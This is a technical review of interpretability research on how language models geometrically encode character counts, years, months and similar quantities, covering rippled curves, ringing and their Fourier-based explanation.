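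The models differ greatly in how well they do the task. Where the wrapped text has a line break, the GPT-2 models predict one only 12% to 20% of the time. Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, reaches 63.8%, and the Gemma 2 models reach 71% to 78%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training data and how much formatted text it contains matter more than model size.

For seven models they trained a one-number linear probe at every layer. At the layer where the probe did best, they averaged the activation vectors by count and applied PCA:

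| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The probes do worse than in Haiku, where R² was 0.985 after layer 1. The best layer is never one of the first two. The texts and widths were different, so the gap is hard to interpret. The scores also predict behaviour poorly. Gemma-3-4B has the second-lowest R², yet the Gemma 3 models place at least 63.9% of newlines correctly. Pythia-160m has a much higher R² but places only 36.1% correctly.

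It takes six components to capture 95% of the variance in Haiku's averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first three capture 97.1%, as the table shows, and the next three together add less than one percentage point, so any ripples beyond the third component must be faint. Sinii and Balagansky likewise found that the helix is usually cleanest in the first three components and that the next three look less regular.

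To check for a helix, they measured the angle of each average vector in the plane of the first two components and computed how that angle changes from one character count to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B the angle changes by 1.94° per step on average, and 99.2% of the steps go in the same direction. In Qwen3-8B the figures are 1.90° and 97.7%. The average change is similar in Gemma-2-9B (1.76°) and GPT-2 (1.82°), but only 80.0% and 57.7% of their steps go in the same direction, so GPT-2's curve often turns back on itself.

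A straight line fitted to the angles gives the period, the number of characters in a full turn. It is 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. The write-up gives the unit as tokens, but the positions are character counts. The first three periods are close to the 150-character line length, which may reflect the range of text analysed more than any periodic mechanism inside the models.

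The rotation does not seem to be uniform either. At 1.94° per character, a full turn would take about 186 characters, not 155. A fitted line gives more weight to steps in the middle of the range, so Llama's curve presumably turns faster there than near the ends.

The curves for Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 run clockwise in these plots, and those for the other two models run anticlockwise. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that the direction of the helix depends on the model, but this does not follow, because PCA leaves the sign of every component arbitrary and flipping one axis turns a clockwise curve into an anticlockwise one.

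They also took sparse autoencoders that other groups had trained for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, and ranked the individual features by how much their average activation varied with the character count. Many of the top features have hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaks near character 62 and one in Gemma that peaks near character 69. In each of the three models, the peaks of the top 20 features are spread over almost the whole line, although GPT-2's tuning curves are less clean. Tiling therefore also occurs in models other than Haiku and in features that weren't learned by Anthropic's crosscoder.

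Finally, the researchers projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected features and compared the resulting curve with the original. In Llama and Gemma the two curves nearly coincide, but in GPT-2 the gaps are larger. This test is more lenient than the one for Haiku because a projection can combine the directions with any coefficients, including negative ones, whereas the Haiku reconstruction used the features' actual activations.

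### Decoder directions outside Haiku

Sinii and Balagansky do not report the cosine similarities between their features' decoder directions. The clearest ringing in these similarities still comes from Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues found it in three dictionaries of different sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the same team trained all three dictionaries on the same model.

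*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question among studies of open models. They plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for quantities such as age, temperature, colour and day of the week, and found smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" vectors to the centre of the "Thursday" vectors shifted the model's output probabilities smoothly from one day to the other. SAE features for these quantities have localised tuning curves, but several features may divide one stretch of an activation curve more finely than necessary or cover it redundantly.

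Bhalla and colleagues also warn that similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues used for clustering, may not be enough to find such a family. They look at which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Ringing is one reason to take the warning seriously, because features for distant values in a family that rings can have similarities around or below zero, so a threshold on similarity does not link them directly. They end up in the same cluster only if a chain of similar neighbours connects them, and one large gap in the tiling would break the chain.

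No one appears to have published a similarity matrix of decoder directions for position features in an open SAE, though one may exist in an appendix or a blog post. The dictionaries are public, so it would take little work to order Llama's top 20 position features by where they peak and compute the 190 pairwise similarities. The result is hard to predict because Llama's hill-shaped tuning curves resemble Haiku's, but its average vectors fit into three dimensions so well that the stripes might be fewer or fainter.

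### The counting curve during training

All of these measurements come from fully trained networks. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Chaudhari followed the counting curve as it formed in a small transformer learning to predict line breaks in synthetic text. All lines had the same width, so the task was simpler than Haiku's.

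Chaudhari reports a phase change, a fairly abrupt transition in which the character counts became ordered along a one-dimensional curve and the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the count subspace early in training had no effect on the network's predictions, but as the curve approached its final shape, the same deletion increasingly suppressed the newline predictions. This is better evidence that the curve matters for the task than the timing alone, because a curve could appear at the same time as the skill without contributing to it.

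Chaudhari links the transition to an escape from a saddle point, where the error is nearly flat in most directions but falls in at least one. Training can stall there before the error drops further. Two signs of this appeared during the transition: the changes to the attention weights were low-rank, meaning confined to a few directions, and the error surface briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting the network with smaller weights slowed the transition. Chaudhari makes no claim about ringing in the abstract, so it remains open whether the ripples appear together with the curve or only later, as the count becomes more precise.

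## Why few dimensions produce ringing

Haiku stores 150 character counts in about six dimensions. Ringing follows from having far fewer dimensions than counts, together with one assumption about which counts should have similar vectors. The argument is linear algebra and doesn't depend on any facts about language.

### Capacity and resolution

Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve as a trade-off between resolution, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable, and capacity, the number of dimensions available. A single axis offers too little resolution, and a separate axis for every count uses too many dimensions.

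After normalisation, the vectors differ only in direction. The directions along a straight line that misses the origin span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is. With 150 counts, neighbouring vectors are therefore at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average, and closer than that towards the ends of the line.

On a circle, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart. To separate them further while keeping all the vectors the same length, the curve must become longer, which it can only do by bending into more dimensions. Suppose the code combines waves that complete one, two and three cycles over the range, each as a sine and a cosine of equal strength. It then occupies six dimensions, and neighbouring counts are √((1² + 2² + 3²)/3) ≈ 2.2 times as far apart as on the circle.

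The three-cycle waves alone would triple the distance between neighbours and need only two dimensions. But they would also give the same vector to any two counts 50 characters apart. The slower waves separate those counts. In the combined code, all the waves reinforce one another only for counts that are close together. At larger distances they partly cancel, and their sum oscillates around zero.

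The number of dimensions a network needs depends on the range it has to cover and on the noise. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Haiku needs fewer dimensions for the characters remaining than for the character count because the characters remaining span a smaller range.

### From a target similarity to waves

In Gurnee and colleagues' toy model, n points are evenly spaced around a circle, and each has a vector of length 1. The model starts from an ideal pattern in which each vector is similar to those of its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. A circle is easier to analyse than a line because it has no ends.

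Let f(d) be the target similarity of two points that are d steps apart. It equals 1 at d = 0, falls to zero within a few steps, and is the same in both directions, so f(d) = f(−d). The target similarity matrix X has f(i − j) in row i and column j. X is *circulant*, which means that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the entry that drops off one end reappearing at the other.

A set of vectors can match this target exactly in n dimensions, but can only approximate it in k dimensions when k is much smaller than n. The best approximation depends on the *eigenvectors* of X, which are lists of n numbers that X only rescales when it multiplies them. Each eigenvector's scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix to X that k dimensions allow, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared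 differences between its entries and those of X.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always Fourier modes, whatever f is. To see why, take a wave cos(ωj) that completes m whole cycles around the circle, so that ω = 2πm/n. Multiplying row i of X by this wave gives

Σ_d f(d) cos(ω(i − d)) = cos(ωi) Σ_d f(d) cos(ωd) + sin(ωi) Σ_d f(d) sin(ωd).

The last sum is zero. For every step d in one direction there is a step −d in the other, where f has the same value and the sine has the opposite sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

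λ_m = Σ_d f(d) cos(ωd).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_m. The same calculation works for the sine wave with m cycles, which has the same eigenvalue, so the modes come in pairs. Only the constant mode, with m = 0, lacks a partner. (If n is even, so does the fastest wave of all, which never survives the cut.)

The numbers λ_m are the Fourier coefficients of f, and adding up all the modes recovers the target:

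f(d) = (1/n)(λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2πd/n) + 2λ₂ cos(4πd/n) + …).

Keeping only k eigenvectors cuts this sum short. For a smooth target with a single peak, the eigenvalues generally fall as the frequency rises, so the cut removes the fast waves. In the full sum, the fast waves narrow the peak and cancel the slow waves everywhere else. Without them, the peak widens and the sum oscillates at distances where the target is zero. This oscillation is called ringing, and it has the same cause as the Gibbs phenomenon.

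The calculation also gives the vectors. Each coordinate of a point's vector is the value of one surviving wave at that point, multiplied by a fixed amount that depends on the wave's eigenvalue, so the curve ripples.

### The five-dimensional case

Gurnee and colleagues reduced their ideal circle to five eigenvectors. These are the constant and the two pairs of waves with one and two cycles. If the target peak is very narrow, cos(ωd) is close to 1 across the whole peak for these slow waves, so their eigenvalues are almost equal. Two points separated by an angle θ then have a cosine similarity of

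s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

The compass code uses this formula, so it is the best five-dimensional approximation to a narrow peak. The similarity starts at 1, reaches zero at 72°, and falls to a minimum of −0.25 near 104°. It returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.20 at 180°. These numbers, like the others for the circle below, are calculated for an idealised case, not measured from a model.

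The peak must have some width, because the slow waves do better than others only when neighbouring vectors are somewhat similar. If every vector were perpendicular to every other, all n eigenvalues would be equal, and any five waves would do as well as the slowest five.

Adding dimensions moves the stripes but doesn't remove them, as long as the target peak is still narrower than the peak those dimensions can form. The similarity first reaches zero at 360° divided by the number of dimensions, which is 72° for five, 51° for seven and 33° for eleven. The first trough also moves inwards but gets only slightly shallower, with a similarity of −0.25 in five dimensions and −0.23 in seven, approaching −0.22 as the number grows.

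No other arrangement could have avoided the overlap. The similarity matrix of n vectors of length 1 in k dimensions has at most k positive eigenvalues, and they add up to n. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all k are equal. The average squared similarity is therefore at least 1/k, or 0.2 in five dimensions.

The five-dimensional curve meets this limit exactly, but so do many arrangements in no particular order. Unlike those arrangements, the curve concentrates its overlap between vectors for neighbouring values, where some similarity is useful. About 92% of the squared similarity is between these neighbours, within 72° of the diagonal, and the other 8% is the ringing.

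### Subtracting the mean

Centring the vectors, as PCA does, removes the constant coordinate, which contributes 0.2 to every similarity on the idealised circle. Every inner product falls by 0.2, including each vector's product with itself, so the new similarity is

s_centred = (s − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2).

The trough deepens from −0.25 to −0.56, and the row then climbs back only to zero. So a step that a researcher might not mention determines whether this curve has a second positive stripe.

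A shared component can hide the negative stripes without changing the curve's ripples. Average activation vectors may share a large component unrelated to the count. If this component is perpendicular to the curve's own vectors and has the same squared length, a similarity of s becomes (s + 1)/2, so the trough rises to about 0.38 and no entry in the matrix is negative. A shared component with a quarter of that squared length would be enough to raise the trough to zero.

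### How narrow the peak has to be

Few dimensions do not always produce ringing. Suppose the target peak is broad, so that the constant, the one-cycle waves and the two-cycle waves have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.1. A bell-shaped peak with a standard deviation of 60° has roughly these weights. The similarity is now

s(θ) = (1 + 1.2 cos θ + 0.2 cos 2θ)/2.4.

It falls steadily from 1 to zero at 180° and never rebounds. The waves beyond the second have so little weight that dropping them changes almost nothing. The full table shows how the peak's width and the subtraction of the mean combine:

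| Angle between points | Narrow peak | Narrow peak, mean subtracted | Broad peak | Broad peak, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 72° | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 104° | −0.25 | −0.56 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| 144° | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.65 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.71 |

The last column contains strongly negative values but no ringing. Centring alone can make distant values look opposed, so a researcher has to check whether the values along the row rise again after falling.

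In five dimensions, the curve turns back up only if the two-cycle waves have more than a quarter of the weight of the one-cycle waves. In the broad example they have a sixth, so it does not rebound. For bell-shaped peaks, the rebound appears when the standard deviation is below about 55°, and the trough falls below zero when the standard deviation is below about 48°. Ringing therefore requires a peak that is narrow for the number of dimensions.

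Sharpening the peak without adding dimensions should therefore strengthen the ringing. Haiku's count probes fit this prediction, since their secondary humps rise as the central peak narrows over the first few layers.

### Lines with two ends, and dilation

The character count runs along a line with two ends, not around a circle. Its target similarity can still depend only on the difference between two counts, but the rows of the similarity matrix no longer wrap around. The eigenvectors are then only approximately sine waves, and they don't come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. For a typical smooth peak, the first eigenvector never changes sign, the second changes sign once, the third twice, and so on up to the fifth, which changes sign four times and so completes about two cycles over the whole range. The resolution is similar to the circle's, because two-cycle waves are also the fastest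 ones kept when the circle is reduced to five dimensions.

The ends of the line distort the pattern. A count of 3 has only two smaller neighbours, so its row shows little more than one side of the peak. After the cut to k dimensions, vectors near the ends can also differ in length from those in the middle. But a rise in similarity at large distances is easier to interpret on a line than on a circle, because it cannot come from the two ends meeting, as Sunday and Monday do in the cycle of weekdays.

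Under dilation, the peak is wider for larger counts. Suppose, for example, that similarity depends on the ratio of two counts and first reaches zero when one is 1.5 times the other. For a count of 10, similarity reaches zero at 15, which is 5 characters away, while for a count of 80 it reaches zero at 120, which is 40 characters away.

Equal ratios become equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so the derivation still works if one measures position on that scale. The waves are regular there, but they look compressed at small counts and stretched at large ones when plotted against the number of characters. Whole-number counts crowd together at the upper end of a logarithmic scale. A PCA that includes each count once therefore gives that end more weight, and its components aren't exact waves on either scale.

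### A simulation with attracting and repelling points

Gurnee and colleagues also obtained ringing without choosing any eigenvectors. Their simulation places 100 points, ordered in a loop, on a sphere of radius 1 in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbors on each side in the loop and repels the other 87 points. The researchers chose six neighbors on each side to match the typical error of Haiku's count probes. In each small time step, the forces change the points' velocities, friction slows the points, and the program puts them back on the sphere.

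The points settle into a rippled closed curve, and the matrix of their inner products shows two rings. With fewer attracting neighbours or more dimensions, the curve bends more and the ringing gets stronger. If the attractive zone keeps shrinking relative to the number of points, the curve comes close to filling the space.

The force formula in the write-up does not match this description. In the formula, the attraction between points d places apart is proportional to 1 − (d − 1)/2, which is zero at d = 3 and negative beyond that, so a point would repel its fourth, fifth and sixth neighbours. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the simulation would need to know which rule produced the published pictures.

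In three dimensions, the simulation produces a curve shaped like the seam of a baseball. It sometimes fails to do so because a curve on an ordinary sphere easily crosses itself, and the points can get stuck in a tangle. The researchers recommend widening the attractive zone until the points form a great circle, then narrowing it again. Alternatively, the points can settle in four dimensions before the switch to three.

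The derivation from eigenvectors gives a different answer in three dimensions. The three largest eigenvalues belong to the constant and the one-cycle pair, so the best approximation to a narrow peak is (1 + 2 cos θ)/3. This falls to −0.33 at 180° without rebounding, and the curve is a flat circle. The seam in plots of the five-dimensional code comes instead from the two-cycle wave on the plot's third axis after centring.

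The curve of a baseball's seam also appears in a packing problem. Gerlach and von der Mosel (2010), in *On sphere-filling ropes*, asked how long a closed rope of a given thickness can be if it lies on a sphere. The thickness limits how sharply the rope can bend and how close two stretches of it can come, much as noise limits how close two counts can be. The thickest possible rope runs along the equator. For certain smaller thicknesses, the paper proves exactly which ropes are longest. The simplest of these resemble the seam of a tennis ball, which has the same shape as a baseball's.

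The construction starts from a stack of parallel circles on the sphere. It cuts the sphere in half through the poles and turns one half until the ends of the cut circles join into a single loop. With four circles, two different turns work and give loops of different shapes but the same maximal length, so the best packing is not always unique. The rope problem is only a parallel, since it has no attraction between neighbours and no similarity matrix. But it shows that a seam can arise simply because a long closed curve has to keep its distance from itself.

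### Sliding the curve along itself

To compare the count with the line width, Haiku's boundary heads need a linear map that moves every point along the curve by the same number of characters. The derivation shows why a curve built from Fourier modes has such a map.

In the full n-dimensional version of the toy model, one can choose the vectors so that shifting all the coordinates by one place turns each point's vector into the next point's. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shift never mixes different frequencies. The shift therefore still turns each vector into the next after the cut to k dimensions, as long as the cut doesn't separate a sine from its cosine.

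A generic rippled curve has no linear map that moves each point to the position of the next. In five dimensions, such a map has 25 adjustable numbers, but moving 150 points this way imposes 750 conditions. Only a very regular curve can satisfy them all. The baseball seam cannot, because in three dimensions the only linear maps that could slide a closed curve smoothly along itself are rotations about an axis, once the space is suitably stretched, and these move points along circles or ellipses. Sliding requires a separate dimension for every sine and cosine in the curve, and the seam has more than three.

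Gurnee and colleagues tested how close Haiku's curve comes to the regular case by comparing how much variance Fourier components explain with how much the same number of principal components explain. Principal components explain the most variance possible by design, and the Fourier components explained at most 10% less. The researchers consider this quite close, since regular waves don't allow for dilation. The result suggests that the curve uses roughly one dimension per wave.

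The comparison is only indirect evidence, however, because low-frequency waves account for most of any smooth curve, and PCA can produce wave-shaped components even from data without a periodic code. The boundary head's matrices are better evidence because they shift one curve along the other.

### Ringing as interference

The same stripes have a second description in terms of connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, returned to the small network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to recover it:

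h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here b is an offset and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Features affect outputs only through the product WᵀW, so Olah and colleagues read each entry of this matrix as the strength of a connection from one feature to another. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the compression also creates unwanted connections, called *interference weights*.

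If the features' directions have length 1, WᵀW is their similarity matrix. Suppose ten position features sit 36° apart on the idealised five-dimensional curve. A feature with activation 1 then contributes 0.65 to each neighbour, −0.25 to each feature three places away and 0.20 to the one opposite. It contributes nothing to the features two or four places away. Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's decoder directions in these terms. Without a limit on dimensions, the directions could be perpendicular, but in a smaller space the matrix has a wider diagonal band and the ringing stripes.

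If the same curve had five features 72° apart, their directions would all be perpendicular and the matrix would show no overlap. A curve can therefore ripple without visible ringing among the features that represent it. In this idealised case, ringing appears only when there are more features than dimensions.

Olah and colleagues use "interference" in a stricter sense, describing interference weights as essentially noise that makes a model's predictions worse or at least doesn't improve them. They consider two definitions, one based on comparing the observed weights with ideal weights and the other on how the error changes when a connection is removed. They warn that their results are preliminary and deserve low confidence.

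A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, uses the second definition and counts a connection as interference only if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In a trained one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" supports "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Overall, though, a connection's strength was a poor guide to whether it was interference, because helpful and harmful connections occurred at all magnitudes.

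The ringing stripes are clearly interference in the geometric sense, because the shortage of dimensions forces the vectors to overlap. Whether they are interference in the stricter sense depends on their effect. The wide band along the diagonal is also overlap, but it is probably useful because it keeps small counting errors small. No one appears to have measured how much the outer stripes add to Haiku's prediction error, though the softmax in the boundary heads already suppresses much of their effect.

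### What "optimal" means here

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal. In the derivation, this means that, for a chosen target similarity and number of dimensions, no other set of vectors comes closer to the target in squared error. Both the target and the use of squared error are assumptions.

The finished curve retains little information about the target. If the target is very narrow, cutting to five eigenvectors keeps only about 3% of the variance among 150 ideal vectors. In Haiku, six components capture 95% of the variance among the averages. The two figures are compatible because Haiku's vectors would correspond to the ones after the cut. Every target with the same leading eigenvalues produces the same curve, so researchers cannot infer a unique target from the curve.

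Squared error is also a questionable measure, because it treats similarities of 0.2 and −0.2 as equally bad when the target is zero. Elhage and colleagues show why the sign matters, using a small network. A purely linear version of the network keeps the strongest components, as PCA does. With a ReLU at the output, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns negative values into zero.

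On the idealised circle, this can reverse the choice of dimensions. Squared error favours keeping the constant mode, which has the largest eigenvalue when the target similarities are never negative. Elhage and colleagues found that for equally important, sparse features the constant direction is the best one to leave out. Without it, the five-dimensional code becomes a four-dimensional code with similarity (cos θ + cos 2θ)/2, which is positive only within 60° of the diagonal. A ReLU would remove all the interference beyond 60°, but it would leave the positive outer stripe of the five-dimensional code. By this standard the four-dimensional code is better, and it uses one fewer dimension.

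Training rewarded Haiku for predicting the next token accurately, not for minimizing squared error in a similarity matrix or balancing forces on a sphere. For line breaks, an exact count matters mainly near the end of a line. A network trained this way could learn a curve that fits the assumed target less well but works better for the layers that read it. The optimality result cannot rule this out, but it does show that ripples are a good solution to a simplified version of the problem. The simulation produces similar curves using a different rule.

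The derivation also assumes that similarity should depend only on the distance between two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces this property to how often words occur together in text.

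## How the statistics of text shape these curves

The derivation of ringing assumed a target in which neighbouring values have similar vectors, but did not explain why a network would learn that target. For words that name months, years or places, the reason may be how often they appear together in ordinary text. For example, a passage that mentions January is more likely to mention February than August. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues derive the shape the vectors must take if a model learns them from such patterns.

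### From word counts to vectors

The theory applies to *word embeddings*, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. Algorithms such as word2vec learn them from a large body of text, using only how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. For unrelated words, P_ij equals P_i P_j. The *normalised co-occurrence* measures the departure from this:

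M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

It is 0 for two words that appear together as often as expected by chance, about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often, and about −0.67 if they appear together half as often.

Karkada and others previously showed that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors is close to their entry in M. People often write January and February near each other, so their vectors are similar.

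### The waves for months and years

Karkada and colleagues assume that within a family of words, the normalised co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the values the words represent. They call this *translation symmetry*. January and February are one month apart, as are November and December, so both pairs should have the same entry in M. The table for the months is then circulant and its eigenvectors are Fourier modes, as in the toy model of Gurnee and colleagues. The target similarity here comes from the text rather than being chosen by the researchers, as it was in the toy model.

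To check the assumption, they counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, using its 25,000 most frequent words and a window of 16 words on either side. For both months and years, the normalised co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval, except in the diagonal entries, which pair a word with itself. They argue that this exception is harmless, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves their order unchanged.

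Exponential decay fixes the size of every wave. If a full cycle has length 2 and the co-occurrence decays over a length σ, the waves with n cycles have an amplitude proportional to

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Waves with more cycles have smaller amplitudes, so the top two principal components contain the one-cycle waves and show a circle. The next components contain the two-cycle waves, which bend the circle into a saddle shape that researchers have likened to a Pringle crisp.

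Years have a beginning and an end, so the waves need not complete whole cycles. If the co-occurrence decays over half the range of years, the paper's formulas give waves of about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles, which account for 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance. The first two trace a horseshoe shape, and the third adds ripples to it.

This account predicts ripples more readily than ringing. With enough dimensions, the similarity matrix reproduces the co-occurrence table, whose entries decay steadily and never rise again. Ringing appears only when the model keeps only a few of the waves, and its strength depends on how fast the co-occurrence decays. In an idealised example, the quantity is cyclic, the model keeps the one-cycle and two-cycle waves, and the mean is subtracted. If the decay length is a quarter of the cycle, the similarity falls to −0.54 and climbs back to −0.52, a rise too small to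 notice in a plot. If the decay length is a twentieth of the cycle, the similarity falls to −0.53 and climbs back to −0.12.

### Comparison with a language model

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the result extends beyond word embeddings by running short prompts, such as "In the year 1776", through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recording the residual stream at the last token. The vectors for the months form a closed, saddle-shaped loop, and those for the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, much as the theory predicts.

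The comparison is largely visual. The theory does not accurately predict the overall size of the waves. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. The theory better predicts the waves' relative sizes and numbers of cycles.

Some deviations from these curves support the theory, because they occur where the text breaks the symmetry. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many articles. "May" is off the circle of months because it is also a common verb. In Gemma, it stays off the circle at every layer if the prompt is the word alone, but moves towards its place if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

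Gemma's similarity matrix for the years also has bright lines parallel to the diagonal, which are easy to mistake for ringing. They appear because the model's tokenizer splits each year into single digits, so years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735 and 1835, get similar vectors.

The theory also helps explain why a linear probe can read a year from a curved representation. The best linear probe approximates the straight line "output equals year" with a weighted sum of the wave-shaped coordinates, which is a truncated Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a quantity like time, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components, provided slower waves always have larger eigenvalues. A few components are therefore enough for a rough estimate.

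### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If months form a circle because writers mention them together, removing those mentions should break the circle. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to 0, the value for unrelated words. They left the other entries alone and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, although they edited the table rather than the text.

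The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had deleted. The explanation is that many other words vary with the season too. "Ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The paper models this with a hidden time of year t. Each word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability at time t is

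P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where the function g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. Averaging over t makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. The eigenvalues of this seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries out of 625 million barely disturbs it.

A smaller version of the test supports the same conclusion. Co-occurrences between the months and ten seasonal words, again without any month–month co-occurrence, were enough to recover the order of the months, but co-occurrences with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

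This result depends on the embedding having fewer dimensions than words. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, including the season. If it had as many dimensions as words, it would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

### Symmetries other than a shift

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a line or around a circle to any finite group of transformations, and to continuous groups such as rotations. If a group's transformations leave all the co-occurrences unchanged, they constrain the eigenvectors. The coordinates of the embeddings then come from the group's *irreducible representations*, its smallest independent building blocks. For shifts around a circle, these are sines and cosines.

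They tested three families of words, treating chords as the words of a musical text:

| Family | Transformations | Text | Average cosine between predicted and learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Shifts around the calendar | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 |
| Major and minor chords | Transposition and inversion | 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 |
| Stars and constellations | Rotations of the sky | Four observing guides | 0.55 |

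The 24 chords, one major and one minor for each of the 12 notes, show how much the text can matter. The symmetry is only approximate, but replacing the entries that exact symmetry would make equal with their average still explains 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The leading waves complete five cycles instead of one as the chords move up through the 12 notes, so chords five notes apart end up next to each other, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths.

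If the major chords were listed by pitch, the five after C would have idealised similarities to it of −0.87, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and 0.87 in this plane. These stripes would come from which chords Bach placed close together rather than from a shortage of dimensions, even though they would look like strong ringing. They would disappear if the chords were listed by fifths.

For the sky, the counterparts of Fourier modes are *spherical harmonics*, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The slowest three reproduce the sphere, and the faster ones make it ripple. Storan and colleagues looked for these harmonics in published activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, for 188 stars and constellations. The average cosine with the prediction was 0.92 for the slowest harmonics and 0.73 for the next set, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects. Five of the seven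 models they examined had the harmonics in the predicted order.

The evidence from text is weaker here. The researchers chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts tracked positions in the sky, so we cannot conclude from them that most writing about stars has this symmetry. They found no sign of it in Wikipedia, which has over a hundred times as much text. They also acknowledge that their theorems cover trained word embeddings, and that applying them to a language model's activations is an empirical step.

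### What distance along a curve means

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives an account that doesn't use word counts. It defines a feature as a *metric space*, a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. The feature's representation manifold is the set of directions the model assigns to those values. The paper assumes that the assignment is continuous and gives different values different directions. A range of years must then become a curve with two ends, and the colour wheel must become a closed loop, though either may bend and stretch.

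Their second assumption is about small distances. For nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d². Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity g(d²) are

√(2 − 2g(d²)) ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

apart, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the step in the quantity. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the quantity, whatever the exact form of g.

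The claim that cosine similarity "encodes" distance therefore applies to short steps added together along the curve. The similarity of two distant values need not follow the distance between them, and can fall below zero and rise again. In the data for calendar dates, similarity stops following distance when the dates are far apart, although length along the curve still fits the distance well.

Exponential co-occurrence violates the second assumption because it has a sharp corner at its peak, where g must be smooth. If the values were spaced ever more closely and the number of dimensions were unlimited, the curve would become infinitely long. Keeping only a finite number of waves rounds off the corner, and the two theories are compatible only when this is done.

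Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colour names and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small. In three dimensions, all three curves go round and also weave up and down. The weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues plotted in two dimensions do the same when plotted with a third component from Mistral 7B.

The curve for the years also shows dilation. The years are almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart than early ones. If each year is measured by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the distance between years has a correlation of 0.99 with length along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers tried this scale after equal spacing had failed,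 so the fit describes the data well but doesn't confirm a prediction. The evidence for colours was weak.

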